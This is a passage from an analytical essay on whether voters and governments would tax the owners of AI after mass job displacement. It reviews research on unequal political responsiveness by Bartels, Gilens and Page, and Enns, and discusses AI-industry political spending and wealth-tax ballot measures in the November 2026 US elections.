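If AI displaced the middle class, many voters would have fewer investments to plan and less reason to study tax policy, while the owners would have more. But a person who lives entirely on a government payment has an obvious reason to learn which party would cut it. Pensioners are already in a similar position, and Lindert finds that several countries have maintained their support for the elderly while moving away from investing in the young. Larcinese notes that unions and well-organized parties can save poorer voters the work of finding out whom to support by telling them. Parties could still do this after full automation, but unions would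 have few workers left to organize.

Politicians may also have cheaper ways to win votes than a payment to everyone, which goes partly to people whose votes it won't change. Building a hospital or military base in a closely contested district directs more of the money to voters who might change their minds. Poor voters might then support a party that keeps taxes low but funds projects in their town.

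AI would make some of these projects less attractive, because a factory or base that employed nobody would do less for the surrounding town. Job losses across the country would also give people in every district a reason to want the same payment. But politicians would still care most about contested districts, and they could send extra cash there as easily as they now send building projects.

A third explanation is Director's law, which George Stigler credited to the economist Aaron Director, according to IREF's *Aaron Director’s Law of Public Income Redistribution*. The law holds that public spending mainly benefits the middle class, while the poor and the rich pay much of the cost. The middle class can secure this outcome because neither the rich nor the poor can easily form a majority without it.

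Postwar pensions partly fit the law, since they often paid more to people who had earned more. But Milanovic's figures don't fit it well, because the poorest tenth gained the most from taxes and cash transfers, the people just below the middle roughly broke even, and the upper half lost. His figures leave out schools and health care, from which the middle class may benefit more.

AI would be more likely to weaken this obstacle than any of the others. A middle class that had lost its wages would have much the same interest as the poor in taxing the owners of AI, and together they would be a very large majority. They might still disagree about how to divide the money. For example, former accountants and lawyers could demand payments based on their old salaries, which would leave less for people who had earned little or were too young to have had a career.

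The majority might also take a long time to form. Lindert notes that people are more willing to support others they see as like themselves, and that ethnic and religious divisions can weaken support for helping the poor. The Depression threatened people in many occupations at once. If AI replaced translators one year and accountants several years later, those who still had jobs might go on thinking that unemployment did not concern them.

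## Whether governments follow the majority or the affluent

Elections could continue and still fail to produce a tax on AI wealth. Voters might not ask for one, or they might ask and the government might not deliver it. Comparisons between countries can't easily separate these failures, because they relate inequality directly to redistribution without measuring what voters wanted. Political scientists who study the United States have examined separately what voters ask for and what the government delivers. Larry Bartels did some of the best-known work on both and brought it together in *Unequal Democracy* (2008, revised in 2016).

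### What voters asked for

In 2001 and 2003, George W. Bush's administration pushed through two large tax cuts that mainly benefited very wealthy people, and most Americans supported them. Bartels argues in *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005) that these supporters were not indifferent to inequality. Three out of four people polled said the income gap between rich and poor had grown over the previous 20 years, and most of them thought this was bad. But most of those who thought it was bad still backed the 2001 tax cut. They also backed repealing the estate tax, a change that favored the rich even more.

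Bartels argues that people largely failed to connect inequality with public policy. He adds in *Are Americans Egalitarians?* that most citizens pay only modest attention to politics, so they often know too little to turn their broad values into an opinion about a particular bill. The 2001 tax cut also gave many ordinary taxpayers a little money, which makes their support for it less puzzling. That small gain can't explain their support for repealing the estate tax, since few of them would ever leave an estate large enough to owe it.

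Voters in the 1981 model know what every tax rate would do to them, so they can't make this kind of mistake. Losing a job to AI would be harder to overlook than the details of the estate tax, but the people Bartels studied had noticed that inequality was growing and still hadn't linked it to the bill. A laid-off accountant might likewise blame foreign competition, or demand a ban on AI in accounting, and never think of taxing the owners of AI.

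### Whose opinions senators followed

Bartels thinks that the public did know what it wanted on the minimum wage and that politicians ignored it. Opinion was strongly and consistently egalitarian, but politicians let inflation reduce the real value of the federal minimum by more than 40% over 40 years.

To see whether this was typical, Bartels (2005), in *Economic Inequality and Political Representation*, compared US senators' votes with the opinions of people in their states. He used a survey of 9,253 people, at least 150 from each state, who placed themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative after the elections of 1988, 1990 and 1992. He grouped them by family income, with one group below $20,000, one between $20,000 and $40,000, and one above $40,000. Each senator had a score based on votes cast in each Congress from 1989 to 1994, from −1 for the most liberal member to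 +1 for the most conservative. He then estimated how closely these scores followed each income group's opinions, after allowing for the senator's party.

The estimates were −0.33 for the low-income group, 2.66 for the middle and 4.15 for the high. The low-income estimate is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. The other two imply that a high-income person's opinion counted about one and a half times as much as a middle-income person's. Bartels found no sign that senators gave weight to the views of the poorest third even in their 1989 vote to raise the minimum wage, though that group's pay was the most directly at stake.

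Richer people vote more, know more about politics and contact their senators more often, but these differences explained only 24% of the gap in senators' responsiveness to the high- and low-income groups. Bartels had no data on his survey respondents' donations; another survey from the period found that the richest quarter of Americans gave almost three quarters of campaign contributions, while the poorest fifth gave 2%. Bartels also points out that many senators are rich and may simply share their affluent constituents' views. His estimates show how closely votes and opinions moved together, but they don't prove that the opinions caused the votes.

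The median voter belongs to the middle group, which seemed to have some influence. This supports the median-voter objection more than the paper's reputation suggests. But AI could leave most of the electorate as poor, relative to the owners, as the bottom third is now. If senators ignore the poor because they are a minority, they would have to listen once the poor became a majority. But greater numbers might not help much if senators ignore the poor because they have no money to give. Bartels worried about a cycle in which technology widens the income gap and unequal political influence then entrenches it.

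Other researchers have not always found the same gap, and its size in the Senate is still in doubt. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reports that Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with two much larger surveys and found no evidence of unequal treatment. In the 2016 edition of his book, Bartels could not rule out that members of the House responded equally to all income groups. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared California legislators' votes with their constituents' votes on the same proposals. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does less income mean less representation?* (2013), rich and poor voters mostly agreed, and where they differed, Republicans leaned toward the rich and Democrats toward the poor. Hayes's *Responsiveness in an Era of Inequality*,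 however, found that senators consistently responded to upper-income constituents from 2001 to 2010.

### The 1,779 policy questions

A legislator's vote may not change the law, so other studies compare public opinion with the policies that governments adopt. The most famous is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It examines responsiveness, meaning how far a change in a group's policy preferences changes what government does.

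Gilens and a team of assistants had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in federal policy. He used the answers of people with different incomes to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. The paper uses the 50th percentile to represent average citizens and the 90th, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, to represent economic elites. For interest groups, it compares the number of powerful lobbies on each side, with each extra lobby counting for less than the one before. The researchers checked whether the government had made each change within four years of the survey.

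Each of the three seems influential when considered alone, but the result changes when all three compete to explain the same outcomes:

| Whose preferences | Estimate when considered alone | Estimate when all three compete |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the model that combined the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favored it, as long as the other two groups were neutral. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent citizens favored a proposal and 45% when four in five did.

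An estimate near zero means that someone who already knows what the affluent and the lobbies want can't predict the outcome any better by learning what average citizens want. Earlier research had found that federal policy agrees with the majority about two thirds of the time. Gilens and Page see no contradiction, because average and affluent citizens often want the same things. In their data, the two groups' preferences correlate at 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. Average citizens could therefore often get the policies they want without having any influence, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence".

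The results also don't mean that the affluent get whatever they want. All three sets of preferences together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The government also changes policy slowly, regardless of who wants the change. Proposals supported by a narrow majority of the public succeeded about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support only about 43% of the time.

Lobbies did little to offset the average citizen's weak influence. Business groups had more total influence than mass-membership groups, mainly because roughly twice as many of them took part in a typical dispute. Labor unions and AARP, the lobby for older Americans, were among the few that tended to side with average citizens. AARP is an encouraging precedent for an economy without jobs because it has organized many people who no longer work.

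### Can the data show who is ignored?

Enns argues that these data can't show whether the government ignores anyone. He mainly criticizes a test from Gilens's earlier work. Because rich and poor people agree so often, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which the two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. He estimated the government's responsiveness on these proposals as 0.02 to people at the 10th percentile of income and 0.46 to people at the 90th.

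Enns thinks this result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists in two sets of data disappears when someone combines them. At a given level of support, proposals that the rich like more than the poor do are more likely to pass. Some invented figures show how this can hide the influence of the poor:

| Poor people in favor | Chance of passing if the rich are keener | Chance of passing if the poor are keener | Average |
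|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | no such proposals | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | no such proposals | 35% | 35% |

In both middle columns, another 20 points of support from the poor raises the chance of passing by 10 points. The average doesn't change, because the proposals most popular with the poor are otherwise the least likely to pass.

Enns tested this by generating 1,000 artificial data sets in which rich and poor people had equal influence. Gilens's method typically produced an estimate of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as Gilens's results from real data. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

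Enns also shows that it would be wrong to conclude that the two groups have equal influence. In another simulation, where only the rich had any influence, the corrected method still gave the poor an estimate of 0.31. The two groups' opinions are so similar that politicians who follow one will appear to follow both.

The 2014 paper used all 1,779 questions, so Simpson's paradox is not the main problem there. Enns objects that its result depends heavily on an assumption about how strongly the errors in measuring different income groups' opinions are correlated. He thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly set this correlation too high. When he treated the public as a single group, policy followed its opinion at least as closely as it followed the wishes of business lobbies. This is mildly encouraging for the skeptics, but the public's opinions have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent,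 so politicians who listened only to the affluent could produce much the same result.

Other critics, including Bashir (2015) and, separately, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, stress that the middle and the rich usually agree, and that the middle often wins when they disagree. Gilens and Page have replied that the middle can win without having influence. Gilens titled his 2015 response to an earlier article by Enns *The Insufficiency of 'Democracy by Coincidence'*. In a later reply on the Election Law Blog, he and Page called some of the criticisms sensible but repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

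That is more than the data can support. Enns has good reason to doubt the near-zero estimate, but his own simulations do not rule it out.

European studies have not settled the matter. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, by Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, extends this research to countries with different party systems. Enns reports that researchers who follow Gilens's approach keep finding large gaps in favor of the affluent, but he thinks several of their methods have the same faults as Gilens's. He also cites work by Mads Elkjær and others in which policy sometimes matches the preferences of middle-income or even low-income people more closely than those of the affluent.

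### Would the middle and the rich still agree?

If ordinary people now get much of what they want because richer people want it too, they could not safely rely on that agreement to get a tax on AI wealth. Gilens and Page list tax policy among the subjects on which average citizens and elites disagree. Proposals that both the affluent and the lobbies opposed were especially unlikely to pass, and most of these were tax increases.

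But the affluent people in these studies are not those who would own the AI. As Enns points out, two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile, about $155,000 in 2022. If AI replaced teachers, lawyers and managers, they would be as eager as anyone else to tax its owners. If Gilens and Page are right that politicians listen to such people, their support would make redistribution more likely, as the skeptics argue.

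How long those allies stayed influential would depend on why politicians had listened to them. Professionals who lost their salaries might keep their contacts and their knowledge of how government works, but they could not keep making the same campaign donations. Bartels found that contacts, knowledge and turnout explained only a minority of the gap, so donations could plausibly explain part of the rest.

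Less is known about the influence of the very rich. Gilens and Page suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires, the people most likely to own the AI systems, have much of what appears in their data as the influence of the affluent. Enns disagrees with them about the affluent but agrees that the superrich probably have too much influence. Neither side can test this with the 1,779 questions, because the surveys did not identify enough people that rich.

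Parties could also divide the majority. Political Science Now's *The Party or the Purse?* summarizes research by Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Adam Zelizer, who find that Americans disagree far more by party than by income. A senator can therefore please rich and poor supporters of the same party on most issues. But Maks-Solomon and Rigby find in *Are Democrats Really the Party of the Poor?* that rich and poor Republicans disagree about economic issues, and rich and poor Democrats about social ones. On those issues, senators of both parties better represent their affluent supporters.

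Even a united majority would be asking for a change in the law, and popular proposals for change have a low success rate. Enns's criticism does not affect that finding, which does not depend on separating the middle from the rich. People who lost their jobs would have an easier time defending an existing program than winning a new one. But the surveys stop in 2002 and cover no period of mass unemployment, and a majority that did not get its way within four years could keep trying.

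### The elections of November 2026

The US midterm elections were an early test of AI companies' political spending. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, a profile of a congressional candidate, names Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors to Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of political committees. After the election, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring AI safety had done well. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's money didn't guarantee victory, but these groups were fighting over how to regulate AI, and owners might spend far more to prevent a large tax on their wealth.

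A California ballot measure tested more directly whether voters would tax great wealth. Proposition 40, which reached the ballot after a health workers' union campaigned for it, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, including their shares in companies. Most of the money would have gone to health care. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. As of the November 9 count, voters had rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%.

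Opponents of California's wealth tax spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Donors to the opposition included Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the state teachers' union also opposed the tax. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*), and California depends heavily on the income tax that rich people pay. The result can't show which of these mattered most, or whether the tax would have passed without the spending.

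The voters decided directly, so legislators ignoring the majority can't explain the result. Too few voters wanted redistribution, though the campaign may have been part of the reason. Gilens and Page's data would have missed the campaign's influence, because they record what people want but not who persuaded them.

Californians were willing to tax high incomes, and in the same election they indefinitely extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000 to pay for education. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026) reports that Washington state voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and that Colorado voters approved a graduated income tax with an 8.4% rate above that level. The campaigns over those measures cost far less. Owners of AI companies might be able to avoid much of an income tax, though, because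 their shares can gain value for years without producing income until they sell them.

All of these voters live in an economy where most adults can still earn a wage, and a single state has more reason than a whole country to fear that its billionaires will move. A margin of less than six points on one proposal is therefore weak evidence of what people would do if they had lost their jobs for good. They may also have fewer options by then, because Californians narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and which legislators can't override. The union wants to try again in 2028, but it would now have to persuade voters to undo the ban as well.
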